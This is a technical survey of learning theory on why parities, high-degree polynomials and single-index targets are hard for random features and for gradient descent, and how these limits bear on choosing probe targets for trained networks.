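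The second target correlates with x₁ directly, so the weights on x₁ grow immediately. The gradient on a unit's x₂ weight includes the correlation between the unit's activity and x₁x₂ · x₂ = x₁, which is now large because the activity depends strongly on x₁. Once the unit depends on both bits, its activity generally correlates with x₁x₂. Since x₁x₂x₃ · x₃ = x₁x₂, this correlation contributes to the gradient on the x₃ weight, so training can find x₃ too. Each term helps training find the next bit, which is why theorists call such a target a staircase.

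For a given ordering of a polynomial's terms, the leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term introduces. The leap complexity L is the smallest leap over all orderings. It is 1 for the staircase above, 2 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ and 3 for x₁x₂x₃.

According to Glasgow, Emmanuel Abbe and co-authors conjectured that SGD needs about d^(L−1) examples, or about d if L is 1. A staircase doesn't reduce the number of examples a kernel method needs, because that number depends on the function's highest degree. With 100 bits, and ignoring constants and logarithms, SGD would need 100 examples for the staircase and 10,000 for x₁x₂x₃, while a kernel method would need a million for either.

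The proof for L = 1 covers a procedure that first trains the hidden layer until it picks out the relevant bits, then fits the output layer. The proof for larger leaps uses an algorithm that is given in advance the coordinate axes the data follow, so the conjecture for ordinary SGD remains open.

The full staircase is a poor probe target because x₁ accounts for a third of its variance and is readable from the raw input. The top term, x₁x₂x₃, is more promising because a random layer of realistic width captures almost none of it, while a network trained on the staircase would easily find the three bits and would probably make their product linearly readable.

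### Why gradient descent fails on large parities

Gradient descent uses its data only through averages. In the statistical query (SQ) model, a learner chooses a function of x and y and receives an estimate of its average, accurate to within a tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples.

When the label is a parity, the only part of each answer that depends on the target is the target's correlation with some function g whose mean square is at most 1. As in the counting bound, the squared correlations of g with all the k-parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² of them can have a correlation with g larger than τ. If the target is any other k-parity, the learner may get the same answer as if the labels were coin flips. So one query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, and T queries can identify the target only if T/τ² is at least of order C(d,k).

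Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so training evaluates a query on an example roughly T/τ² times. The bound means that gradient methods can do little better than trying every subset of k bits. With 100 bits, modern hardware could search all 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets of size 10, but not the 10²⁹ subsets of size 50. The training methods with proofs are far less efficient than this limit allows, because they need on the order of d^(k−1) examples, which is 10¹⁸ for d = 100 and k = 10.

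An algorithm that looks at individual examples can still learn parities easily. If the bits are written as 0 and 1, the parity is the sum of the chosen bits modulo 2, so each labelled example gives a linear equation for which bits were chosen. About d examples determine the answer, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. A few wrong labels make this method fail, although they have little effect on methods that use averages. SGD can even emulate Gaussian elimination in a specially constructed network, so the difficulty comes from using ordinary networks and training.

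The SQ bound, like the counting bound for fixed features, applies to a class of parities, so a learner could still succeed on one of them. It does not explain why training also fails on a single parity known in advance, such as the parity of all d bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that this failure occurs in two-layer ReLU networks that start from Gaussian weights and are trained to maximise the correlation between output and label, with Gaussian noise added at each step. If k is large enough and the step size is moderate compared with the noise, the correlation for any fixed k-parity is still below e^(−k/18) after T steps, except with a probability of about T·e^(−k/18).

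Shoshani and Shamir prove that the gradient is tiny for almost all weights, so training amounts to a random walk that has almost no chance of reaching the rare weights where the gradient is large. With 512 units, noise of standard deviation 1 and a thousand steps, the theorem only starts to apply at parities of about 1,600 bits, but in practice networks already fail on much shorter parities. They conjecture that the same holds for SGD and for a very broad class of architectures.

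### Sensitive functions in transformers

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) calls parity the most sensitive Boolean function because flipping any one input bit changes its value. Transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot express parity if each attention head attends to only one position. With ordinary attention and layer normalisation, they can express parity but fail to learn it in practice.

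Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look for the reason in the initial weights. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has, at every sufficiently large input length, many inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. A parity has no such inputs, even if it involves only two of the bits, and neither does the function that returns the first bit. A random transformer therefore almost surely computes neither function at those lengths.

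The paper overstates the theorem when it describes these functions as provably unlearnable. The theorem concerns random weights, and training can reach weights that a random draw would never produce. It also concerns very long inputs. For a two-layer transformer of width 128, the theorem gives N^26.75 such inputs of length N, which is more than the number of N-bit strings until N passes 200. In the paper's experiments on 100-bit strings, every trained model returned the first bit perfectly.

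Models trained on the full parity of 100 bits failed, and the results for parities of 5 to 50 of the bits followed a similar pattern. But each training set had only 10,000 strings. If learning a k-parity of d bits takes about d^(k−1) examples, a 5-parity of 100 bits would take about 100 million, so these failures are weak evidence about transformers in particular.

The proof also limits how much one input bit can change the activations at the last position, where the model gives its answer. As the input grows, a linear probe at that position in a random transformer would need larger and larger weights to read even the first bit. The limit does not apply at the bit's own position, so an untrained baseline can depend heavily on the position probed.

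### Full parities and the initial weights

Large parities are hard to learn, but the parity of all d bits is an exception for some initial weights. In the majority vote from the first gradient step, with 101 bits and weights of ±1, a unit's activity has a correlation of 0.04 with the full parity, exactly as large as its correlation with a single bit. With Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir's bound puts the typical correlation with the full parity below 0.00001. Gaussian weights make the bits count unequally in the vote, which removes the regular alternation that matched the parity.

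Abbe and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with ±1 initial weights and order d⁴ ReLU units classifies the parity of all d bits perfectly after one gradient step. Order d² units are enough if the ReLU is capped at 5. Parities that leave out a constant number a of the bits are also learnable, with a width of order d^(4+2⌈a/2⌉). With Gaussian initial weights, however, a polynomial-size network trained by noisy gradient descent stays exponentially close to chance on every parity of at least half the bits, for any polynomial number of steps.

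Networks with ±1 initial weights can still learn the full parity when noise with a standard deviation of order 1/d is added to those weights. Abbe and colleagues found that networks with three hidden layers showed some learning on 50 bits at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, but they found none at those values with more bits. Setting a fraction of the initial weights to zero, or drawing them from −2, −1, 1 and 2, also prevented learning.

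In the single-step theorem, only the output weights are trained and the hidden layer stays at its random initialization, so the full parity is already linearly readable from wide enough random features with ±1 weights. It would be a bad probe target for such a network, since the untrained baseline could score perfectly. It is also a bad target for a network with Gaussian initial weights, because it isn't linearly readable before training and training doesn't change that. When k and d − k both grow with d, SGD with large batches and limited precision fails to learn a parity of k of the d input bits from any initialization that is symmetric in those d bits.

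### The usable range of k and d

A parity suits a probe test if C(d,k) is much larger than the layer's width and the network can be trained on about d^(k−1) examples. The table gives both quantities for a layer of 5,120 units. The last column omits constants and logarithms.

| Bits (d) | Parity size (k) | Highest average R² from random features | Training examples, d^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 19% | 27,000 |
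| 30 | 5 | 3.6% | 810,000 |
| 100 | 3 | 3.2% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.13% | 1 million |
| 100 | 5 | 0.007% | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003% | 1 million |

The best targets are parities of few factors over many bits. The ratio of C(d,k) to d^(k−1) is about d/k!, so the usable range widens with more bits and narrows with more factors. With 1,000 bits, 5,120 random features on average cannot represent even XOR, the easiest parity for a network to learn.

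These rates assume that the network is trained with the parity as its label. A language model is trained to predict text, so training favors computing a particular parity only if it helps with prediction. If simpler functions of the same bits also help, the training target may contain a staircase, and the model could then learn parities much larger than those in the table.

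## High-degree polynomials and functions of one hidden direction

For continuous inputs, polynomials become harder to fit with random features as their degree rises, much as parities do when they involve more bits. A linear readout of about d^ℓ random features of d inputs can fit the part of a target up to degree ℓ, but almost none of the higher-degree part. Training the features by gradient descent can overcome this limit when the target depends on only a few directions in the input space, because it can find those directions.

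### Fitting a target degree by degree

Suppose the input is a random point on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Each coordinate then has variance 1 and, for large d, is almost Gaussian. Any function of finite variance splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. The degree-k part is a harmonic, meaning a polynomial of degree k that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of lower degree. For example, x₁x₂x₃ is a harmonic of degree 3. The cube x₁³ isn't a harmonic, because it correlates with x₁, but x₁³ − 3x₁ is very close to being one.

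Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied a layer of N units whose weight vectors are random points on the unit sphere in d dimensions. They proved that if N is well above d^ℓ and well below d^(ℓ+1), then as d grows, the best readout fits the part of the target up to degree ℓ almost perfectly and misses all the variance above that degree. The error therefore falls in steps as the layer gets wider, one step per degree. The theorem holds for each fixed target, not just on average over a class, and for readout weights of any size.

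Random features can fit the lower degrees only if the activation function has a component of each of those degrees. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and |z| has only even-degree components. A single hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights and zero biases therefore cannot represent any part of a degree-3 harmonic, whatever its width. Many networks start with zero biases, so a probe on their first layer before training can score zero on a cubic label for this reason alone. Nonzero biases or a second hidden layer remove the restriction.

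Ghorbani and colleagues used ReLUs with a shifted threshold in their simulations. On up to 100 inputs, random features did no better than a constant prediction at fitting a simple quadratic, which adds half of the squared coordinates and subtracts the rest. When the researchers instead pointed the hidden weights along the coordinate axes and again trained only the readout, the network did much better than a constant prediction, even on a sum of cubic terms, xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ. These features were also fixed, but they had been chosen with knowledge of the target.

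The theorem concerns large d, but the counting bound for fixed features also gives a ceiling at any particular size. The harmonics of degree k span a space of

B(d,k) = (2k + d − 2)/k · C(d + k − 3, k − 1)

dimensions. For 100 inputs and degree 3, that is 104/3 × 4,950 = 171,600. A layer of 5,120 features can therefore capture at most 5,120/171,600, or 3.0%, of the average degree-3 harmonic. If rotating the inputs leaves the distribution of the features unchanged, as it does for Gaussian weights, the symmetry argument for parities carries over, and 3.0% is the ceiling on the expected R² for every degree-3 harmonic.

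Polynomials of degree 2 or less span 5,150 dimensions here, slightly more than the layer's 5,120 features. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) places the width at which random features begin to fit quadratics near d²/2 for d inputs, so this layer is right at that threshold. With 1,000 inputs, pure quadratics would span about 500,000 dimensions, and 5,120 features would capture at most 1.0% of one.

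The number of labelled examples, n, also matters, as it does for parities. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, when n and N are far apart, the smaller one determines what degree ridge regression can fit. With 10,000 labels and 100 inputs, the ceiling for degree 3 is 5.8% even for an infinitely wide layer. These limits also hold for lazy training of a fully connected network of any depth. However, a lazy network that trains its hidden weights has more features per unit, so it can fit one degree higher at the same width.

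The limit on n comes from how similar the training inputs are to one another. In the low-degree parts of the features, different inputs overlap enough for the probe to combine evidence from many examples, but in the high-degree parts, almost no input overlaps with any other. The high-degree parts therefore act like an extra penalty on the weights. A probe with almost no penalty of its own can still fit every training label, but it fits the high-degree part of the target with narrow spikes around the training inputs, which hardly affect its predictions elsewhere.

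The test error of a weakly penalised probe has an additional peak when the number of labelled examples, n, is close to the number of features, N. An untrained baseline with 5,120 features and 5,000 labelled examples might therefore do badly even on an easy label.

### How hard a single neuron is

A single neuron, ReLU(w·x + b), depends on one direction but contains parts of many degrees. Yehudai and Shamir proved that random features cannot approximate some neurons closely. For standard Gaussian inputs and large enough d, there is a bias b of size at most 6d⁴ + 1 that makes every neuron with a weight vector of length d³ hard to approximate. With probability exponentially close to 1 over the random features, any readout u₁f₁ + … + uᵣfᵣ with a mean squared error of 1/50 or less must satisfy

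r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(c₃d)/(200d⁴),

where c₃ is a positive constant. So the number of features, the largest readout weight or both must grow exponentially with d. The paper's introduction gives the length of w as d², but the formal theorem has d³. The features can be almost any functions of a random linear transformation of the input, which includes untrained fully connected networks of any depth. For features without this structure, the theorem guarantees only that some weight vector of this length is hard.

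The proof adds about 6d² neurons with different biases and alternating signs to make a fine zigzag function of w·x. When the direction w is random, this zigzag has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance. If a moderate number of random features with moderate weights could approximate every neuron in the sum, they could also approximate the zigzag, and they can't. But the errors from approximating each neuron add up, so the argument rules out only very accurate approximations.

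The required accuracy is extreme. A ReLU's output scales with its weights and bias, so a squared error of 1/50 for a neuron with weights of length d³ is equivalent to 1/(50d⁶) for one with weights of length 1. With 100 inputs, that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Random features could be far less accurate than this and still account for nearly all of a typical neuron's variance. The constant c₃ is also unspecified, and with 100 inputs the bound is below 1 unless c₃ is at least 0.24.

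Kamath and colleagues proved that it takes exponentially many features to fit, with any loss below ¼, every neuron whose weight vector has length up to order d³ and whose bias is up to order d⁴. Their bound has no condition on the readout weights. They found exponentially many zigzags that are nearly uncorrelated with one another, then applied their bound for classes of nearly uncorrelated functions. This loss is also absolute, not a share of the neuron's variance.

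For a probe, the share of variance at each degree is more informative. The table lists these shares for a weight vector of length 1 and Gaussian inputs.

| Degree | ReLU(w·x), active on 50% of inputs | ReLU(w·x − 2), active on 2.3% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.3% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 34.1% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 19.2% |
| 5 and above | 1.4% | 12.0% |

An ordinary neuron with small weights and no bias therefore doesn't contradict the claim that random features can learn simple functions. With 100 inputs, a random layer wide enough to fit all quadratics would reach an R² of about 0.97. The degree-4 part would add only 0.02 but take up 4.4 million more dimensions. Each further gain in accuracy requires a higher degree, so a neuron that is easy to approximate roughly can still be very hard to approximate precisely.

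The more selective neuron is a much better probe target. About 65% of its variance lies above degree 2, and the ceilings for each degree imply that 5,120 random features of 100 inputs can explain at most about 36% of its total variance. Yet gradient descent can easily find the direction w, because the neuron's output correlates directly with w·x.

### How a gradient step finds the direction

Both neurons are single-index targets, which have the form y = g(v·x) for one hidden direction v of length 1. A multi-index target depends on a small number r of such projections. If v were known, learning a single-index target would be a one-variable problem, however many inputs x has. Random features cannot take advantage of this structure because they are spread over all directions.

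For Gaussian inputs, how quickly gradient descent finds v depends mainly on the information exponent of g. Any g of finite variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated polynomials of one Gaussian variable z. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent is the lowest degree with a nonzero weight in this sum. It is 1 for the two neurons above, 2 for |z| and 3 for z³ − 3z.

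Suppose a hidden unit's weight vector w has length 1 and overlap ρ = w·v with the hidden direction v. The correlation between the unit's activation and the target is a sum of terms proportional to ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, one for each degree that both functions contain. If the activation function contains every degree and the target's information exponent is k, the sum starts at ρᵏ, so the gradient that pulls w towards v is of order ρ^(k−1). A random weight vector has an overlap of about 1/√d, so this gradient is initially of order d^(−(k−1)/2), the same power of d as for a k-parity.

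With n examples, the random error in the gradient has length about √(d/n). If k = 1, the pull doesn't shrink with d, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough for it to exceed the error. A step large enough to outweigh the initial weights then gives most units a substantial component along v or −v. The units still differ in their biases and in what remains of their initial weights, and a readout can combine them to approximate g.

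Jimmy Ba and co-authors analysed this single step in 2022, with the numbers of inputs, units and examples growing in proportion. After a small step, the features were better than the initial ones, but a readout could not beat the best linear function of the raw input. After a large enough step, the readout could beat that linear function for some targets, and it outperformed a wide range of kernels.

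Also in 2022, Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi proved a similar result for polynomials of degree p in r hidden directions. They assumed that the degree-2 part of the target involves all r directions, and they removed the linear part of the labels before the gradient step. Taking one step on the hidden layer and then training the readout needs about d²r + drᵖ examples, compared with dᵖ for a kernel method. With d = 100 inputs, r = 2 directions and degree p = 4, that is about 22,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constants.

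The step lets a probe decode many functions of v·x from the layer, including high-degree ones that were not part of the training target, provided the units vary enough along v. A successful probe for a single-index label therefore shows that training found the direction v, but not that it learned the function g.

### One cubic, three ways to learn it

The third Hermite polynomial, y = z³ − 3z with z = v·x, shows how much the training method matters. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that kernel methods treating all directions alike cannot beat a constant prediction on this target with far fewer than d³ examples.

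A single large gradient step doesn't help here, because the pull towards v is of order 1/d and stands out from the random error only when n is also of order d³. Many small steps need fewer examples, since each has to increase the overlap only slightly and the pull grows with the overlap. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath proved in 2021 that one-pass SGD, which uses each example once, needs about d^(k−1) examples when the information exponent k is 3 or more, which is about d² for this cubic.

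SGD can learn from even fewer examples if it uses them more than once. The label y is uncorrelated with z, but y > 2 exactly when z > 2, and y < −2 exactly when z < −2. One can therefore estimate v by keeping only the examples with |y| > 2, flipping the sign of the inputs whose labels are negative, and averaging the inputs. With 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 examples, about 45 examples remain, and their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with v.

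This works because a nonlinear transformation of the label can have a lower information exponent than the label. The generative exponent, which Damian and co-authors introduced in 2024, is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can have. It is 1 for this cubic and at most 2 for every polynomial of one projection.

SGD can perform such a transformation by taking two steps on the same example. The first step changes the unit's input on that example by an amount that depends on y. The gradient at the second step multiplies y by a function of the changed input, so it contains powers of y such as y² and y³. In 2024, Jason Lee and co-authors proved that a two-layer network trained by reusing examples in this way can learn any fixed polynomial of one projection from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

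| Method | Examples needed for z³ − 3z | With 100 inputs, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of rotation-symmetric features | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| One-pass SGD | d² | 10,000 |
| SGD that reuses examples | d, times logarithms | 100 |

Transforming the label does not make a parity easier to learn. Any label with only two values can only be rescaled and shifted, so its information and generative exponents are the same. A network trained to predict z³ − 3z itself could therefore find v from far fewer examples than a network trained to predict some binary labels with the same information exponent.

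### Several directions and deeper networks

Recent work extends these results to several hidden directions. Damian, Lee and Joan Bruna showed in 2025 that an algorithm can find the directions in stages, using those it has found to reveal others. About d^(k/2) examples are enough, or d if that is larger, where the hardest stage determines k. They also proved that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot succeed with fewer. Later that year, another group proved that an ordinary two-layer network, trained one layer at a time, can learn typical multi-index targets from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. Singh and colleagues add that the initial units must be diverse enough for noisy gradients to reveal the target.

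Depth helps with targets that don't reduce to a few directions. One example is g(p(x)), where p is a quadratic in all the inputs and g is another polynomial. In 2023, Zihao Wang, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee proved that for many such p, a three-layer network can learn the composition from about d² examples, whatever the degree of g. If g is quadratic, the composition has degree 4, so a kernel needs about d⁴ examples. In 2025, Yatin Dandi and co-authors extended this to deeper hierarchies, in which each stage of training reduces the effective dimension of the problem for the next stage.

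The degree-4 part of g(p(x)) would be a better probe label than p(x). With 100 inputs, 5,120 random features can capture at most 0.12% of the degree-4 part, while p(x) is only quadratic, so a probe might largely recover it before training.

### The sawtooth and the claim of an exponential gap

Ganguli and Constantinescu make a stronger claim about composition in the July 2026 paper that contains the parity experiments described earlier. Their input is a single angle on a circle, so the difficulty cannot come from the number of inputs. The target is a sawtooth, made by composing a tent-shaped function with itself L times. Each composition doubles the number of teeth, so a network of depth L and width 2 can represent a sawtooth with 2^(L−1) peaks.

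The tangent kernel favours low frequencies, and adding layers to the network it comes from doesn't change this. Its strength at frequency k falls like 1/k² at every depth tested. The paper concludes that the kernel needs at least order 4^L examples to learn the sawtooth, whereas the best possible method for this class of networks needs only about L⁴.

The proof of the kernel bound has a gap. It takes a lower bound on the error of any method on the hardest function in a large class and applies it to the sawtooth, which need not be the hardest. If the bound held for the sawtooth, it would hold for every method, including the one that supposedly needs only L⁴ examples.

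A rough count suggests that the kernel needs about 2^L examples for a fixed accuracy. To fit a wave of frequency 2^(L−1), it must be able to fit the lower frequencies too, and there are about 2^L sine and cosine waves up to that frequency. For L = 12, this is about 4,000 examples before allowing for constants and noise, compared with 17 million for 4^L. The growth is still exponential in L, but the gap is much smaller than the paper claims.

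The comparison is with a statistical limit, not with the performance of a trained network. Ganguli and Constantinescu acknowledge that gradient descent fails on the sawtooth. From about L = 5, none of their training runs recovered it, and all ended up predicting its average value. They therefore used parities to show a trained network outperforming the kernel.

Those experiments are also weaker evidence for an exponential gap than they appear. The researchers estimated that the kernel needs about 800,000 examples to learn the 4-parity of 30 bits but gave it at most 10,000, so it was bound to fail. The difference of four to six orders of magnitude they report is in test error, not in the number of examples needed. They also say that the kernel's error stayed at the baseline of about 1, but it was clearly lower on the 3-parity of 30 bits. There are only 4,060 such parities, so the degree-by-degree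 account predicts some learning from 5,000 examples.

Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that the advantage of trained networks depends on the target. On smooth, low-frequency waves, the kernel did about as well as a trained network when both had few examples, and better when both had many. The sawtooth would make a poor probe target, because 5,120 random features of one angle could in principle represent it up to about L = 12, while the trained networks already failed at L = 5.

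## How the input distribution changes what is hard

The limits on random features described so far assume that the input bits are independent and balanced (equally likely to be +1 or −1), or that continuous inputs vary equally in all directions. Text and network activations rarely meet these assumptions. Most properties of a text are rare, many occur together, and a layer's activations often vary much more in some directions than in others. Any of these differences can make a label that is hard under the assumptions easy to decode from an untrained network, and can also make it easier for a network to learn.

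### Biased bits

Suppose two independent bits are each +1 with probability 0.9. The last column of the table shows the linear function of the bits that best fits their XOR by least squares.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability | XOR | 0.8x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.81 | +1 | 0.96 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.64 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.09 | −1 | −0.64 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.01 | +1 | −2.24 |

The fit has the wrong sign only when both bits are −1, so a linear probe on the raw bits is 99% accurate. Always answering +1 would be 82% accurate. The fit explains 78% of the variance, compared with none when the bits are balanced.

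To see why, write each bit as its mean, 0.8, plus a deviation z with variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Then

x₁x₂ = 0.64 + 0.8z₁ + 0.8z₂ + z₁z₂.

The two linear terms have a combined variance of 0.46, and the product z₁z₂ has a variance of 0.13. A linear function can represent everything except the product, which makes up 22% of the total variance.

Multiplying out a k-parity in the same way gives one term for every subset of its bits. If each bit has mean μ, the average degree of these terms, weighted by their mean squares, is k(1 − μ²) instead of k. For example, a 10-parity of bits with mean 0.8 has an average degree of 3.6. Rare properties lower the degree much further. If four independent properties each occur in 1% of texts, a linear function of the four bits explains 94% of the variance of their parity. Hardly any text has more than one property, so the parity mostly indicates whether any of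 them is present.

The counting bound still applies to the highest-degree term. For 100 bits with mean 0.8, a layer of 5,120 random features captures at most 0.13% of z₁z₂z₃z₄, averaged over choices of the four bits, but this term accounts for only 1.7% of the 4-parity's mean square. A researcher could use the highest-degree term as the label by subtracting the mean from each bit before multiplying. If the bits are independent, the new label is uncorrelated with each single bit. In the XOR example, though, 81% of the new label's variance comes from the 1% of inputs where both bits are −1, so the test would need a large dataset.

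Biased input bits help trained networks too. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that its conditions for learning a parity of log n out of n bits hold for most distributions with independent bits, but not when the bits are balanced.

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, used biased inputs to teach a network a parity of 25 out of 50 bits, far more bits than SGD can learn from balanced inputs. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, using ordinary SGD on both layers. Half of the training inputs were balanced, and in the other half each bit was −1 with probability 2%. About 37% of these biased inputs contain exactly one −1, and their label is −1 if that bit belongs to the parity and +1 if it doesn't.

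The network learned to compute the parity on balanced inputs, but networks trained only on balanced inputs or only on biased ones did not. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) explains why biased inputs are not enough. A network can use them to identify the relevant bits, but nearly all biased inputs have a similar number of −1s. The training data would therefore be the same if the target function equaled one parity on those inputs and a different parity on balanced inputs.

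This mixture greatly extends the range of parities that could serve as probe targets. On balanced inputs, 1,024 random features with independent, identically distributed weights can explain less than a hundred-billionth of the variance of a 25-parity of 50 bits. The trained network computes the parity with a linear readout of 1,024 hidden units. A researcher can therefore test the probe on different inputs from the ones that make the label learnable.

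### Inputs concentrated in a few directions

For continuous inputs, the number of random features needed depends on how the variance is spread. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, analysed inputs with d dimensions in which the target depends on only d₀ directions. The inputs have variance r² in each of these directions and variance 1 in all the others. The researchers proved that, for large d, fitting the part of the target up to degree ℓ takes about D^ℓ random features, where D is the effective dimension:

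D = max(d₀, d/r²).

A kernel method needs about the same number of labelled examples. The table gives the numbers for 1,024 dimensions and 16 relevant directions, ignoring constants.

| Variance in each relevant direction (r²) | Share of total variance in the 16 directions | Effective dimension | Random features for degree 2 | Random features for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 1,024 | 1 million | 1 billion |
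| 16 | 20% | 64 | 4,096 | 262,144 |
| 64 | 50% | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

A layer of 5,120 random features could fit only the linear part of the target in the first row. In the last row it could fit cubics, although half of the input variance is still in directions unrelated to the label. A random unit weights all directions similarly, so directions with higher variance contribute more to the variance of its input, w·x. In the last row, the 16 relevant directions account for half of that variance, so the unit responds to them strongly without any training.

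Ghorbani and colleagues tested this with a degree-4 polynomial on inputs of the same size, 1,024 dimensions with 16 relevant directions. The error of random features depended strongly on r², while a trained network's error was lower and depended much less on r².

A similar pattern appears on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The researchers compared a trained two-layer network of 4,096 units with a random-features model that had the same number of trainable parameters, which required 321,126 units. The two had comparable accuracy on the original images. The researchers then added noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, which spread the variance over more directions. The random-features model lost accuracy rapidly, while the trained network lost much less. Clothing categories are therefore a poor probe target on the original images but a better one on the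 noisy images, even though the labels are the same.

Concentrated inputs help random features only if the label depends on the directions with high variance. In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the coarse structure of the images with noise of matching covariance, leaving only the fine detail to carry information about the label. Kernels for lazy training then lost accuracy much faster than trained networks. All their real data were images, so the size of the effect in language-model activations is unknown. The size would depend on the label as well as the layer, because two labels on the same inputs can depend on directions with very different variances.

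### Correlated attributes

Bits that are individually balanced can still be correlated with each other, and this can lower the effective degree of a parity. Suppose x₁ and x₂ agree on 95% of inputs. On those inputs x₁x₂ = +1, so the 3-parity x₁x₂x₃ equals x₃, and x₃ alone predicts the parity with 95% accuracy. If x₃ is balanced and independent of the other two bits, it explains 81% of the variance. Similarly, a 4-parity that includes x₁ and x₂ equals the XOR of its other two bits on 95% of inputs. If those two bits also agree 95% of the time, independently of the first pair, the 4-parity is +1 on about 90% of inputs, so always guessing +1 is about 90% accurate and a probe has little left to decode.

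Some combinations of attributes never occur. When one of the four combinations of two attributes is missing, their XOR is linear, because a linear function can take any values on the other three. If −1 means present and 1 means absent, the XOR of two properties that never occur in the same text equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. If the second property implies the first, as being a poodle implies being a dog, the XOR equals 1 + x₁ − x₂.

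This gives a simple way to check any XOR label, by counting how often each of the four combinations of the two bits occurs in the dataset. The best accuracy of a threshold on the two bits is one minus the frequency of the rarest combination, or 99% in the biased example. This accuracy is only a lower bound on how well an untrained baseline could do, since the label may also correlate with something else in the text, such as its length.

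Correlations among the relevant bits also help networks find them, as in the altered inputs that Daniely and Malach used. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) considers a family of such distributions and concludes that all but the uniform one leak information about the relevant bits. On these inputs, even a one-layer transformer can solve the parity problem.

A ceiling such as N/C(d,k) therefore does not automatically apply to a real dataset. It gives a reason to expect that a label is hard, but confirming this requires running the untrained baseline on the same inputs as the trained probe. Measuring how much of the label the single attributes explain also helps, since that part needs no product features.

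### Do learned features need special inputs?

If the right inputs can remove the difficulty for both random features and trained networks, learned features may have an advantage only on specially chosen inputs. The case of large parities is consistent with this, because networks can learn them from helpful inputs but not from balanced ones. Ordinary gradient training therefore does not learn large parities distribution-free, meaning under every input distribution. According to *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026), all earlier proofs that learned features have a computational advantage assumed a specific input distribution.

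There is also some evidence that the advantage disappears without such an assumption. In 2025, Karchmer and Malach proved that if SGD can learn a class of functions under any input distribution, then with high probability a combination of random features can approximate the target. The number of features is polynomial and depends on the number of gradient steps and the numerical precision. Their theorem concerns an average over targets, so it leaves open whether fixed features can represent every function in such a class.

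In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed an open problem at the Conference on Learning Theory. Suppose that a network with S parameters, trained for T steps, can learn every function in a class to a small error under every input distribution. They asked whether the dimension complexity of the class must then be at most a constant times S·T. They also asked a similar question about statistical query (SQ) learning, with the number of queries divided by the squared tolerance in place of S·T.

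Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VALG*, ran an AI system for learning theory on both questions. It settled neither, but it proved that the answer is yes under extra restrictions. An automated evaluation rated its progress at 2.25 to 5.25 out of 10. The highest-rated result covers two-layer ReLU networks without biases. For such a network f, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. So if every target changes sign when x does and the network's error is below 1/(2(n + 1)) for n input bits, every target must be a linear classifier of the raw input. Without extra restrictions, the answer to both questions turned out to be no.

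### A class that is learnable under every distribution

Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, answered the SQ question in September. The class has m blocks of m² bits. A function in the class has one AND for each block, which can involve any of the block's bits or their negations, and it is true if at least one of these ANDs is true. With two blocks of four bits, one such function is

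(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₆ and x₇ and x₈).

A 2010 theorem by Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov implies that the dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some positive constant c.

The class is learnable because at least one simple rule always does slightly better than chance. If the label is noticeably more often true than false, or the reverse, the rule can always predict the more common label. Otherwise, the label is true on nearly half of the inputs, so at least one of the m ANDs must be true on at least 1/(3m) of them. That AND is never true when the label is false, so using it as the prediction is correct on every input where the label is false and on some where it is true. Its accuracy is at least ½ + 1/(5m), which is 52% for m = 10.

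Boosting turns this small advantage into high accuracy. It repeatedly gives more weight to the examples that the current rules get wrong, finds a new rule that beats chance on the reweighted examples, and combines all the rules. Reweighting changes the distribution of inputs, but the argument above holds for every distribution, so a rule that beats chance always exists. For large parities of balanced bits, an SQ learner cannot efficiently find a simple rule with a comparable advantage.

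Searching for a good AND within a block takes most of the queries. Patel used a 2025 algorithm that does this with about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For large m, this is far fewer than 2^(cm).

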